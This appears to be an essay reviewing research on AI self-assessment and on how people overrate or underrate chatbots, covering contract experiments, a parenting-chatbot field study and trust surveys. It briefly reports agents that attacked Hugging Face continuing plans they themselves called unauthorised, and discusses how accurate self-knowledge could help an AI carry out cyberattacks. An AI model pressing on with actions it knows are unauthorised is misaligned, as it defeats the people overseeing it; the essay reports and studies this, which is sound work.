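Most evidence on self-assessment concerns models that overrate themselves. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, models gave failed solutions at least a 70 per cent chance of success in 62 per cent of estimates, but gave successful solutions less than a 30 per cent chance in only 11 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 was the one clear exception. Three-quarters of the way through a task, it put the chance of success at 17 per cent on average, when the true figure was 27 per cent.

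Whether it is worse for a model to overstate or understate its ability depends on how the estimate is used. For a manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent, overstatement is worse, because it leads to bad work rather than some missed help. For someone deciding what precautions a model needs, understatement is worse, because it leaves a real danger unguarded, while overstatement only leads to unnecessary precautions. Understating ability is therefore the safer error in a chatbot that gives medical advice, but the more dangerous one in a model being assessed for hacking ability.

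The wording of a refusal can also mislead users about what a model can do. A user who takes "I can't help with that" literally will underrate a model that refuses only because of its safeguards. "I won't help with that" would give the user less reason to infer anything about the model's ability.

Better self-knowledge in models would bring risks as well as benefits. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too optimistic, so they accepted too many contracts. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned from failure to accept fewer and earned much more. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can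 tell in advance which steps will fail is more useful to an attacker. Overconfidence therefore limits some of the harm current models could do, but they warn that this limit could disappear quickly.

### Evidence on underrating models

The best evidence that people underrate models comes from a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of Dewey's real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a sensible person might have made. In their example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice about where to install one, or about baby food.

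Parents trusted the chatbot Dewey less after seeing it make strange mistakes than after seeing it make more reasonable ones. Of those who saw the strange mistakes, 39 per cent chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, and only 1.3 per cent went on to use it. Of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49 per cent chose the link and 3.3 per cent used the chatbot. Yet most of Dewey's answers were highly useful. A bizarre misunderstanding would be a sign of serious confusion in a person, and the parents seem to have interpreted Dewey's mistakes the same way.

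This reasoning is behind much of the reassurance that people take from silly mistakes. However, the parents only had to decide whether to take advice from Dewey. Somebody who thinks a chatbot is stupid will probably also think it's harmless, but the experiment didn't measure that.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) gives indirect evidence on whether people believe a model is kinder than it is, which is a mistake about its conduct. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a set of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The study shows that people assume a model is like them, which isn't quite the same as assuming it is kind.

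Expecting an agent to behave like a person could still mislead someone. Most people would expect a colleague who had just called a plan unauthorised to drop it, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face called their plans unauthorised and then continued with them.

Researchers could test misplaced reassurance more directly by showing one group a model's polite refusals, a second its silly mistakes and a third neither, then asking everyone how often the same model would complete a simulated attack like those run by AISI. Comparing the guesses with the actual results would show whether people underrate the model, and whether its manner or its mistakes are responsible. For now, the claim that a model's harmless appearance falsely reassures the public rests mainly on studies of other judgements.

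### Why people rely on systems they distrust

A person can distrust AI in general and still use it all day without contradicting herself. If she thinks a chatbot is wrong four times in ten but would be right only three times in ten on her own, she will still expect to do better by copying its answers. Even under the payment rule used by Marcoccia and colleagues, where a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, copying makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Their participants who had access to AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that number is roughly the chance they gave themselves of being right, their decision to answer made sense, and their mistake was to overestimate that chance, as the overconfident models did in the contract experiment.

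General trust is also a poor guide to trust in a particular answer. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments found the machine more trustworthy than a person at judging images and populations, but not at judging emotions. A poll question about trust in "AI" covers all such tasks at once, and people may also answer it with jobs, privacy or the conduct of AI companies in mind. Those worries don't give them a reason to doubt a particular answer about, for example, the colour of a football shirt.

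People sometimes rely on AI without deciding to trust it. In the last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants followed the AI's advice even though they hadn't asked for it. Someone who avoids chatbots on principle may still absorb an AI summary at the top of their search results.

Distrusting a chatbot because it makes mistakes does little to protect people from misplaced reassurance, and may even encourage it. A user who has noticed real errors may check its answers more carefully. But if she also concludes that something so unreliable couldn't carry out a cyberattack, her distrust has led her to underestimate what it can do.
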